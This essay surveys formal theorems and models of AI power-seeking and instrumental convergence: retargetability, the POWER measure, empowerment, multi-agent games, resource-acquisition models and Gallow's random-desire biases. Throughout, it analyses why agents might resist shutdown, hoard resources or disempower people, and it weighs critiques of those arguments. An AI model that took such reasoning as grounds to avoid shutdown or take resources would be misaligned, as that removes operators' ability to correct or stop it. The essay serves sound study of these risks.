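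Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, and that it was reasonable to study the easy case first, as physicists do with a spherical cow. Ngo answered that the convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and that almost none of them carry over to the neural networks people use in practice. He called an optimal policy in table form a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, would not take over the world.

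Turner then gave a more careful version of his argument. Suppose the laws of physics would make an agent a god if it performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing the series immediately would be optimal for the vast majority of goals, but we shouldn't predict that a real agent will do so, since even a very clever one may never discover the series. Turner thought shutdown was different, because if we can see that most goals are better served by staying on, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

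This argument requires much less than optimality, because the agent only has to notice one fairly simple fact. It compares the agent with people in ability but not in motive, and researchers can test whether a given system notices that fact. The argument leaves open whether the system would act on it. Ngo also raised the possibility that it wouldn't, suggesting that training might tend to produce agents that follow rules instead of planning towards results.

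Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but he now takes them to be about utility functions that a system represents internally and uses to choose among plans, rather than about the optimal policies for a reward function. On that view, anyone applying a theorem to a trained system first has to show that the system contains such a utility function.

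### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. The pairing argument works for a maximizer because swapping the utilities of two outcomes moves its choice from one to the other. Many procedures that don't maximize anything also have this property. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if permuting its parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

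Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as {ghost} and {cherry, apple}. Let θ be the procedure's parameter, which might be a utility function, a training reward or the position of a dial, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure ends in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ that works for every θ:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

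By Proposition 3.4, which uses the same pairing as before, at least as many members of every orbit then favour B as favour A.

To get a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli use n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. The procedure is *n-retargetable* if three conditions hold for every θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each of the parameters φ₁·θ, …, φₙ·θ favours B.
2. Each of them belongs to the set of parameters that the modeller allows.
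3. Two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points in the orbit.

Theorem 3.6 says that in every orbit, we then have

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A).

To prove it, suppose that *a* members of the orbit favour A, and apply φ₁ to each of them. A permutation never sends two parameters to the same place, so this produces *a* distinct parameters, which are allowed and favour B by the first two conditions. Applying φ₂ to the original members produces another *a*, and by condition 3 none of these are in the first batch. Together, the n permutations give n × *a* distinct members that favour B.

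The proof fails without condition 3. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function that depends on how we assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. It favours the ghost when their numbers, in that order, are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and a fruit in the other three cases. Starting from any case that favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's number gives a case that favours a fruit. Each ghost case therefore leads to two fruit cases, but different ghost cases lead to the same fruit cases, so the count is three to three instead of two to one.

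### From maximizers to random choice

A maximizer is 2-retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, as the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0 showed. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the set of options B contains n copies of the set A, and the swaps between A and its copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then the procedure favours B over A under at least n times as many permutations of the utilities as it favours A over B. If we relabel the outcomes and move their utilities with the labels, the procedure receives the same list of expected utilities, so its choice must follow the relabelling.

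This covers agents that minimize utility. It also covers *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose each outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility, and *satisficers*, which choose at random among the outcomes above some threshold. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each rule, depending on which of the three utilities the ghost has:

| Decision rule | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 | Average |
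|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Lowest utility | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational (temperature 1) | 0.7% | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Random outcome | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always the ghost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first five averages are equal because those procedures respond only to utilities. If we shuffle the utilities in every possible way, each outcome gets each utility equally often, so such a procedure must end in each of the three outcomes a third of the time. The agent survives in two of those outcomes, so the average is 67% whether it is trying to get the best outcome or the worst.

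A random chooser is retargetable even though it ignores its parameter and no permutation changes what it does. The definition only imposes a condition on parameters that favour the ghost, and with a random chooser, none do. The random chooser is also n-retargetable for every n, because n times zero is zero, while the maximizer's majority is only two to one. A larger majority in Theorem 3.6 therefore doesn't mean that a procedure tries harder to survive.

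The last row is the "stubborn" procedure, which runs into the ghost for every parameter. No permutation can change this, so the procedure isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply.

Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has no utilities. A procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1, but keeps him alive otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the result, so survival has a five-to-one majority, even though there are still only three outcomes. If the number is the position of a dial, this majority depends entirely on how someone wired the dial, and wiring five of the six positions to the ghost would reverse it.

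### What is left of seeking

For Turner and Tadepalli, a policy seeks power if it leads to states with high POWER. A Pac-Man that picks its outcome by lottery does this two times out of three. So their theorem no longer requires an agent that resembles a rational person or even has goals. This weakens the charge of anthropomorphism, because choosing by lottery doesn't require human motives.

However, we also learn less about seeking from the theorem. Instrumental convergence is about means, so an agent should stop choosing to stay on when staying on is no longer useful. A maximizing delivery robot does this, powering down if we make Off its best outcome. A robot that picks Off, Dock or Road at random stays on two-thirds of the time whatever the utilities are, so it isn't using survival as a means to anything.

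An obedient robot also satisfies the theorem's conditions. Suppose the delivery robot accepts three commands, "go to Off", "go to Dock" and "go to Road", and always obeys the current one. Swapping "go to Off" with either of the other commands changes where it goes, so it is 2-retargetable and "tends to seek power", even though it powers down whenever someone tells it to.

The obedient robot is safe because its operators can change the parameter θ at any time. If training had permanently fixed "go to Road" as its goal, switching it off later could keep it from reaching Road, and the usual worry would return. Theorem 3.6 doesn't distinguish between the two robots because it doesn't represent who can change θ, or when.

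Turner interprets the theorem more narrowly than it is stated. He has described the results as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning they decide based on, for example, how many diamonds or paperclips a choice leads to. This excludes the lottery and the dial. But we then need evidence that a given system decides this way, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

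We can write down the whole procedure for a lottery or a dial. A training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, but usually nobody can calculate in advance which one. Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to argue that we can sometimes still predict a tendency to seek power. In this case the training process is retargetable, while the policy it produces seeks power.

They begin with the player's first move, for which there are five actions. One of their learners tries out actions for 100 rounds, mostly repeating the best one so far but sometimes exploring at random, and ends up with a policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If it explores 10% of the time, it finds the best action with a probability of at least

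1 − (1 − 0.1/4)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Turner and Tadepalli show that this learner is 4-retargetable from climbing down the ladder to the other four actions. The task is tiny, but the learner starts without information about the rewards, so the result is about learning and not only optimal choice.

Next, Turner and Tadepalli let the reward depend on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach many more final screens than one who stays. If 50 times as many final screens require leaving as staying, then in every orbit the reward functions that make an optimal agent leave outnumber those that make it stay by at least 50 to one. An agent that picks a final screen at random and then follows a policy that reaches it also tends to leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that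 pressed random buttons would rarely get out of the room, so even the agent that picks its final screen at random has to be very good at the game.

Trained agents may not be retargetable. The basic version of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games from the screen, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which the player needs to leave the first room. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. Since DQN never gets an item, it receives zero reward throughout training whatever the weights are, so changing them can't change what it learns. It stays in the first room under every weighting, just as the stubborn Pac-Man always runs into the ghost.

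But if the learner can explore three more rooms, swapping the key's weight with the sword's, as before, can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli also list holding both a sword and a key as a possible final result. If the learner can get both, leaving is better for all positive weights, so the argument doesn't need a swap.

The claims about the game have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
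|---|---|
| An agent that maximizes reward over final screens tends to leave | Proof, assuming that leaving makes many more screens reachable |
| An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of items tends to leave, by at least three to one | Proof, assuming that it can reach each kind of item |
| DQN isn't retargetable out of the first room | Inference from its published score of zero |
| A learner that can explore three more rooms is retargetable | Informal argument about what it would learn |
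| Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game, is even more retargetable | Expectation based on how well it explores |
| Better learning algorithms are more retargetable in general | Speculation |

Turner and Tadepalli support the last claim with another example. If the only reward is for being in the game's initial state, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, only a strong algorithm finds it and learns to finish the game. Useful training methods have to work for many tasks, so they plausibly become more retargetable as they improve. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli argued that reinforcement learning agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn complex enough sequences of actions, not because they lacked an incentive to stay on.

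But if developers can direct a training process towards almost any outcome, they can also direct it towards accepting shutdown. Thorstad examines this theorem among others, and his point about designers seems especially relevant to it, because retargetability gives them a choice. Whether better algorithms lead to more power-seeking depends on how well developers make that choice.

### What the theorem still assumes

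A single parameter value can stop a decision rule from being retargetable. If all rewards are zero, permuting them changes nothing, and a learner that gets no reward in Montezuma's Revenge tends to stay in the first room. So if the modeller allows the all-zero reward, no permutation can change the choice for every reward function, and the training process isn't even simply retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this reward from their analysis of learning algorithms.

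Even with all permutations available, a procedure's defaults can affect its choice more than its utilities do. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over outcomes, which might describe what people normally do, and samples from its best part. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. They conjecture that it also holds if every outcome in B has at least as high a base probability as every outcome in A.

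Suppose instead that the delivery robot's base distribution comes from drivers who nearly always park and switch off at closing time, so that it gives Off 90% and Dock and Road 5% each. The robot samples from the best half of this distribution:

| Rank of Off among the three outcomes | Probability that the robot stays on |
|---|---|
| Best | 0% |
| Second | 10% |
| Worst | 20% |

The robot does respond to utilities, but powering down is the more likely choice under all six permutations. Language models start by learning to imitate human text, so an agent built on one may also have strong defaults. Researchers would have to measure how much changing the agent's goal changes its choices before applying the theorem to it.

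The theorem also has to apply to outcomes, not just actions, because the two can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless they first climb down the ladder. If a procedure is retargetable over the five actions, it tends to choose one of the other four, and the player dies. If it is retargetable over later outcomes, and survival leads to more of them than death does, it tends to choose climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that retargetability over actions seems less worrying and less useful in practice.

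To find out whether a robot chooses actions or results, engineers could rearrange the depot so that a different command leads to Road. A robot that keeps giving the old command was choosing an action, while one that switches to the new command after seeing the change was probably choosing the result. They would need to test shutdown separately, by changing what the robot must do to stay on, because a robot may choose its routes for their results and still respond to the power switch by fixed routine.

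## Choosing what to call power

A delivery robot that chooses at random among Off, Dock and Road "tends to seek power" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because two of the three outcomes leave it running. Few people would say that a robot choosing at random seeks power. The theorems are about POWER, which measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals. How much we can learn from them about power in the ordinary sense depends on how closely POWER matches that sense.

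### Money and physical restraint

POWER is based on a philosophical view called the *dispositional* view, which Turner and colleagues support with two everyday examples. People say that money is power because it is useful for many goals. Someone under physical restraint finds most goals harder to pursue and so has little power.

The theorems could have used a different definition of power. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Dahl's definition needs two parties, whereas the delivery robot has a POWER of 3/4 at Dock even if the building is empty. There was also no settled concept to copy. Guido Parietti argues in *On the Concept of Power* that decades of debate have dealt mainly with how power works and hardly ever with what it is.

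### The comparison with empowerment

Researchers already had a formal measure of something similar. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about after n steps.

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that empowerment can give strange results. Suppose a robot at a hub must drive to one of three bays and then straight back. If n is odd, the robot can end up in any of the three bays, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If n is even, it must end up at the hub, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment keeps alternating between these two values as n grows. POWER, by contrast, approaches 0.625 as the robot becomes more patient, if rewards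 are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot spends half its time at the hub, where the average reward is 1/2, and half in the best of the three bays, where it is 3/4.

Empowerment can also miss choices that an agent makes along the way. Suppose a robot enters a yard through one of two doors, then moves into one of two bays and stays there. In the first version of the yard, each door leads to a different bay, while in the second, both doors lead to both bays. In both versions, the robot can be at either door after one step and in either bay after any later step, so its empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit for every n. But only in the second can it go through the left-hand door and end up in the right-hand bay. At γ = 0.5, its POWER at the entrance is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

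In cases like these, the paper argues for POWER because it "returns intuitive answers". It acknowledges that someone could repair empowerment by looking at whole trajectories instead of single moments. POWER's advantage also depends on the discount rate γ. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 2/3 in both yards, since a door the robot passes once no longer matters. The main theorem about shutdown covers only this long-run case.

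### Is intuition another analogy?

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, relies on intuition even more openly. He asks readers to imagine not yet knowing their goal in life. They would earn money, make connections and study, which would help whether they became a janitor or President. He says this has a "clear analogy" in reinforcement learning, and he goes from that analogy to the formula for POWER.

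He then calculates POWER on small grids to see whether it behaves as expected. On a grid of nine cells, POWER is higher in the centre than in a corner. The centre is at most two steps from any other cell, while opposite corners are four steps apart. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. A far-sighted agent has high POWER mainly in a few cells near the middle of the maze.

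So the measure passes if it ranks situations roughly as a person would, which is a test of resemblance to a familiar case. A defender can reply that any exact definition has to start from ordinary usage, or there would be no reason to call it a definition of power. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one *explication*. He required the new concept to be similar to the old one but allowed it to differ where that made it more useful. For example, zoologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, although people once called them fish.

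This reply adequately defends the definition. Intuitions about a word are reasonable evidence of whether the word fits. The proofs don't depend on those intuitions, so every theorem still holds if we rename POWER "G0034", as McDermott suggested doing with computer routines. But those intuitions are not evidence that a machine with a lot of G0034 will behave like a rich or influential person. Anyone who infers this from the name has moved the analogy into the definition.

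The intuitions also conflict with the measure in some cases. A commenter on Harris's post gave three:

- Fred wants to buy a used car, and both he and the seller would accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. Fred publicly commits himself to paying no more than $5,000. He now has fewer options but a better bargaining position.
- Every decision in life closes off some options, so babies seem to have more power than adults.
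- A superhuman machine built only to make paperclips would be bad at achieving other goals, but most people would still call it powerful.

Harris answered that the value of Fred's commitment depends on the situation, and he accepted the reasoning about babies. He expected the paperclip machine to build up POWER first, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware that would serve many goals, and then to use it all up making paperclips. He put its final POWER at zero. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a machine that has turned the whole universe into paperclips and can no longer do anything else would actually have a POWER of 1/2, the same as an agent that has shut down.

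### What the agent knows how to do

Babies count as powerful partly because POWER includes every policy an agent could follow, even ones it has no way of finding. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some policy has you choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win.

They construct an environment in which the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half the actions take the agent left and half take it right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one particular action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach both states on the left, but it will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right.

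To deal with this, they define a version of POWER for *bounded* agents. It replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. For a patient agent with uniform rewards, the results are:

| Position | Agent that knows every action | Agent that doesn't know the two special actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Left | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Under this measure, an agent that acts completely at random starts with a power of only 1/2, so an agent can gain power just by learning.

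The bounded measure is closer to what people mean by power, but the table also shows that the theorem doesn't hold for it. Under the theorem, states with more options have more POWER, so right ranks above left. For the agent with incomplete knowledge, the order is reversed. To calculate the bounded measure for a trained system, researchers would need to know which policy the system would follow for each goal, and they can't learn that from a map of the environment.

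### Trade school and the charge of tautology

Turner and colleagues argue that defining power as the ability to achieve goals does not make it true by definition that agents with goals seek power. They use the example mentioned earlier, in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal less often. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner retells it as a story suggested by his co-author Rohin Shah.

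A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. After trade school, they can still go to college. Suppose that only careers carry a reward, with each reward independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the school leaver is very patient:

| First choice | Careers still available | POWER afterwards | Share of goals for which it is optimal |
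|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each career is equally likely to be the best. If the best one requires college, going to trade school first only delays it. POWER depends on how good the best available career is on average, while the last column depends on how often each route leads directly to the best career.

In this case most optimal agents don't seek POWER, so it isn't true by definition that they do. The two choices share some outcomes, as on the one-way street, because trade school also leads to college. Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of proving that agents always seek the future states with the most power. He also admitted that one of his earlier theorems was "a bit tautological". That theorem related how much certain futures contribute to POWER to how often they are optimal, but calculating the contribution requires already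 knowing how often they are optimal.

Thorstad still finds it unsurprising that agents would seek power in this sense, which he takes to mean getting into a better position to achieve their own goals. This follows from how he presents the model, with the distribution of reward functions representing the agent's uncertainty about its own rewards. An agent that doesn't know what it will want has an obvious reason to keep its options open. But in the original paper, the distribution can also represent an observer's uncertainty about the agent. An agent that knows its goal may have no use for POWER, like a school leaver who has already decided to become a doctor.

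### From keeping options to ruling people

Nothing so far involves power over anyone else. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they talk about instrumental convergence. His comparisons with money help to show how far apart they are:

| Claim | What it says about intelligent agents | A similar claim about people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals | Money helps with most plans |
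| Goal Pursuit | Many agents would probably pursue those things | Most people work for money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would take over the world if they could |

Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This comparison with a person is legitimate because it only has to show that Goal Realization can be true without the stronger claims, but it doesn't show that an AI system would have similar scruples.

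The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on the third claim, and Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, or arguing for a different claim. He thinks their theorems best support the claim that a system already pursuing catastrophic goals will resist shutdown. That would explain why people might fail to stop such a system, but not why it would have those goals.

This describes the gap fairly but understates what the theorems cover. They apply to most goals, including harmless ones. An agent that wants to save whales may save more of them if it stays on. So the theorems support Goal Realization for at least one means, staying on, and also support Goal Pursuit if the agent acts on its goals nearly optimally. They don't cover how much harm an agent would do to stay on.

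The theorems don't include anyone to harm. In the environment with two rooms, nobody tries to switch the agent off, and it shuts down only if it chooses to. Turner and colleagues nevertheless write that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". To derive this, a modeller would have to add an operator, give the agent a way to block the operator, and specify the consequences of doing so. If blocking the operator damages the agent's only road, for example, fewer goals will favour blocking.

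The paper offers only the conjecture mentioned earlier about whether agents would also take resources from others. It also cites work on games in which a computer-controlled character became hostile when it minimized a human player's empowerment and helpful when it maximized that empowerment. Designers made the player's empowerment the character's objective, so the results don't show that an agent pursuing some other goal would reduce someone else's empowerment as a side effect.

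Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. First, agents might need as many resources as possible to keep their options open. He replies that valuing options doesn't mean valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might itself close off options. Second, seeking POWER might already be dangerous. He answers that an agent could equally seek POWER to benefit humanity or drink green tea. This shows that the definition doesn't imply hostility, but harmless goals can still bring an agent into conflict with people when both need the same thing. To find out when that happens, we need a model with more than one agent.

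### POWER with several agents

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, takes a first step toward extending POWER to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). He defines a player's POWER as the best reward they could expect given how everyone else plays, averaged over the goals they might have. In *constant-sum* games, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if others lose. He proves that in these games the players' combined POWER is never less than that total, and equals it only when each player is already playing a best response to the others.

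For example, suppose two players each show a coin. Ann wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a point from Ann if they differ. If both always show heads, Ann could win a point by continuing to show heads, and Ben could win one by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the sum is 2, even though their points always add to zero. If both choose heads or tails at random, neither can expect to gain by changing, and the sum falls to zero. Players have less power to exploit each other as they stop making mistakes.

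Stavrianos calls the general idea "power-scarcity". But the theorem assumes a constant-sum game, in which the players' interests are opposed by definition, so it doesn't show that capable agents come into conflict. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for games in which everyone receives the same payoff. Its more general link between scarcity and conflicting goals is a hypothesis.

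In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Simon Suo (2022, the latter posting as simonsdsuo) drop the assumption of opposed interests. They place a "human" and an "AI" in a maze with 31 cells and give them statistically independent reward functions. The human first learns a policy for each of its possible goals without a trained AI in the maze. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies, and the AI learns the best responses to them. Finally, they calculate both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and measure the correlation between the two. A correlation of −1 would mean that whatever raises one agent's POWER lowers the other's by a proportional amount, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

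| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals are unrelated. Short-sighted agents that can't share a cell both lose POWER when they stand next to each other, so they have a common interest in keeping apart. Under the same rule, when the agents are far-sighted, the AI has the most POWER in positions from which it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. In a reply to the commenter with the car example, Harris added that the AI gains from being able to trap the human but prefers not to do it, because guarding the corridor would restrict its own movement.

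The middle column has negative correlations even though the agents can pass through each other. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so the AI can change the human's reward just by moving. If each agent's goal depended only on its own position, neither agent could affect the other's POWER, and the correlation over all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. This part of the result therefore comes from the choice of goals, like the results that changed when goals could depend on an action log.

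The trap is better evidence of conflict, because blocking a corridor would matter even to a human who cared only about its own position. But the human in this model never adapts to the AI. The calculation also measures how valuable each position is to the two agents, not what they do there, and the trade school example shows why these can differ. The results are evidence that unrelated goals can lead to competition over positions in a small maze. Harris calls them "direct experimental evidence" for instrumental convergence, but they come from optimal policies calculated for a model and include no observations of trained AI systems.

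### Taking the word out

We can test an argument about power by replacing "seeks power" with what the theorems mean by it: "tends to reach states from which the best available reward, averaged over many reward functions, is higher". Suppose a manager at the delivery company says the robot seeks power and draws the following conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the definition |
|---|---|
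| The robot will avoid a permanent shutdown | Lasting alternatives to Off, and goals and a decision rule that favour them |
| It will gather as many resources as it can | Evidence that more resources help with its actual goal and aren't a detour |
| It will take power away from the staff | A model that includes the staff, in which the robot's gains reduce what they can achieve |
| It will try to take over the company | All of the above, plus evidence that it would accept the costs and the harm |

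If we replace the word "power" with its definition, none of these conclusions follows immediately, but the first is much better supported than the others. The corollary about shutdown compares only the lasting outcomes an agent can reach and doesn't mention POWER, so the case for expecting the robot to avoid shutdown would be just as strong if the manager never used the word "power". The claim that the robot will take over the company would lose its only apparent connection to the theorem.

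## Whether models built on other assumptions agree

The best supported conclusion so far is that the delivery robot will avoid a permanent shutdown, but it comes mostly from one family of models, in which goals are rewards for states and the environment has a symmetry. If researchers who start from different assumptions reach similar conclusions, we have less reason to suspect that these two assumptions produced the result.

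### When agreement counts as evidence

The biologist Richard Levins defended this way of reasoning in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a population simplifies, so a biologist can't tell from one model whether a result comes from the population or from the simplification. Levins proposed building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

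The philosopher Michael Weisberg described the procedure more exactly in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). Researchers look for a result that several models share, identify the structure that produces it in each, and find out which changes make it disappear. One of his examples is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the pesticide increases the prey's share of the total population. It still does if the modeller limits how many prey the land can feed, so the result doesn't depend on unlimited food.

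Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may also agree because they share a false assumption. If ten models of a fishery all assume that sea temperature is constant, their agreement isn't evidence that it is. So agreement helps only with doubts about the assumptions on which the models differ.

### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions. At each of finitely many steps, an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources such as energy or machines, others produce them, and the agent can use resources gained in one region in any other. Its utility is the sum of the values of the regions' final states, and it follows a feasible plan with the highest utility. The model has no probability distribution over goals.

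Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a region the agent is indifferent to, valuing all its states equally. They call a plan for such a region a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones. If the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes at least one resource-producing action in that region. Their Theorem 3 extends this to a region the agent cares about, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose in that region.

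Their example is the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Changing a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but 1s may count for more in some regions than in others.

Suppose people live in region h, which has four 1s, while a second region has four 0s and a weight of 1. If the agent leaves h alone, it can burn two of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns everything in h, it can turn all four 0s into 1s:

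| Weight of h | Total if it leaves h alone | Total if it burns all of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

If the agent burns h, it gains 2 in the second region but loses four times h's weight. It therefore burns h whenever that weight is below 0.5, as Theorem 3 implies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent doesn't leave h alone, whatever its values are. The last row is an exception, because h is already as the agent wants it. If two of h's bits had been 0, the agent would have burned or changed at least one of them. That case is more worrying, because the people in h may want those bits to stay 0.

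In his 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that this model doesn't show what critics of AI need to be shown. It is no surprise that an agent that cares nothing for a region will use it up. He cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. If the agent does care about people, Theorem 3 describes a trade-off of a kind that moral philosophers have long studied. They have proposed many ways to block the worst trade-offs, such as moral constraints, priority for the worst off and limits on how much utility any gain can add. Thorstad asks why a system clever enough to overpower humanity should have preferences as crude as counting 1s. He also points out that someone has to set the weight of h, presumably the designers, and that they could easily make it large. (His version of the model adds up utility over all steps, whereas the original counts only the final state, but these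 objections don't depend on that.)

The table supports his point about weights, since any weight above 0.5 protects h. But a large weight protects people only if the agent values the right things about their region. An agent that puts a huge weight on 1s in h has an especially strong incentive to get rid of the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this mismatch because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support this claim. He is right, so the model leaves open whether designers can specify what people value.

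The theorems also prove less than the talk of stripping a region suggests. They guarantee one action that produces resources, and that action could be buying something from the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent will trade as long as trade brings in more than force. To argue that taking over the region would be worthwhile, they cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in its biomass. This support comes from measurements of the real world, not from any likeness between machines and people. But the figures cover only what the agent could gain. What it would lose in a takeover depends on how people would respond, which the modeller has to specify.

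The model also provides little information about shutdown, because the agent isn't part of any region. A modeller can represent the agent's death by stipulating that some states leave it with no effective actions, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this solution ad hoc.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its desires. He gives each complete way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy the agent, and assumes that the agent maximizes the expected value of this number. The numbers are random, subject to three constraints:

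- We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well.
- Each world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how well some worlds satisfy the agent tells us nothing about the others.

For some results, he also assumes that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution. He mostly considers "grand world" decisions, in which different acts always lead to different worlds, so the agent can care about what it did as well as what came of it.

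Under these constraints, in a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds three biases when the agent has three or more acts to choose from or makes a sequence of choices.

An agent with randomly drawn desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and a third to any of four with equal probability. If the agent's desires are normally distributed, it chooses these acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, so it is less likely to be very high or very low, and therefore less likely to be the highest of the three.

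Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and each day it can take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should plan ahead, but Gallow finds this bias toward keeping later choices open on both of the main views. On one, the agent picks a complete plan and sticks to it, and four of its five plans begin with waiting. On the other, it predicts its own later choices, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

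Suppose the agent can either keep its current desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. If the three possible results are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals.

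Gallow denies that these biases amount to a drive to survive or to disempower people. A future without people might offer the agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. A plan to eliminate people would also depend on how they reacted, which could leave a lot to chance. A bias can also make an act more likely than others without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

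His best example is Russian roulette. The agent can stop safely or play a round that kills it with probability 1/6, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the bias towards later choices favours playing, even though it risks the agent's life. If there are at most two rounds, the agent commits to a complete plan, and its desires are normally distributed, the probability that it stops immediately is only about 36%.

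That number relies on treating death as just another world, which we expect to satisfy the agent as well as any other. Assuming that desires are independent is also as strong a constraint here as it was for IID rewards. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow defended his account of rationality as standard expected utility theory. He said that objections should be to the distribution, but he wanted objectors to say which one they would use instead. He also said that the biases he describes can conflict, because an act that allows more choices later may also leave more to chance.

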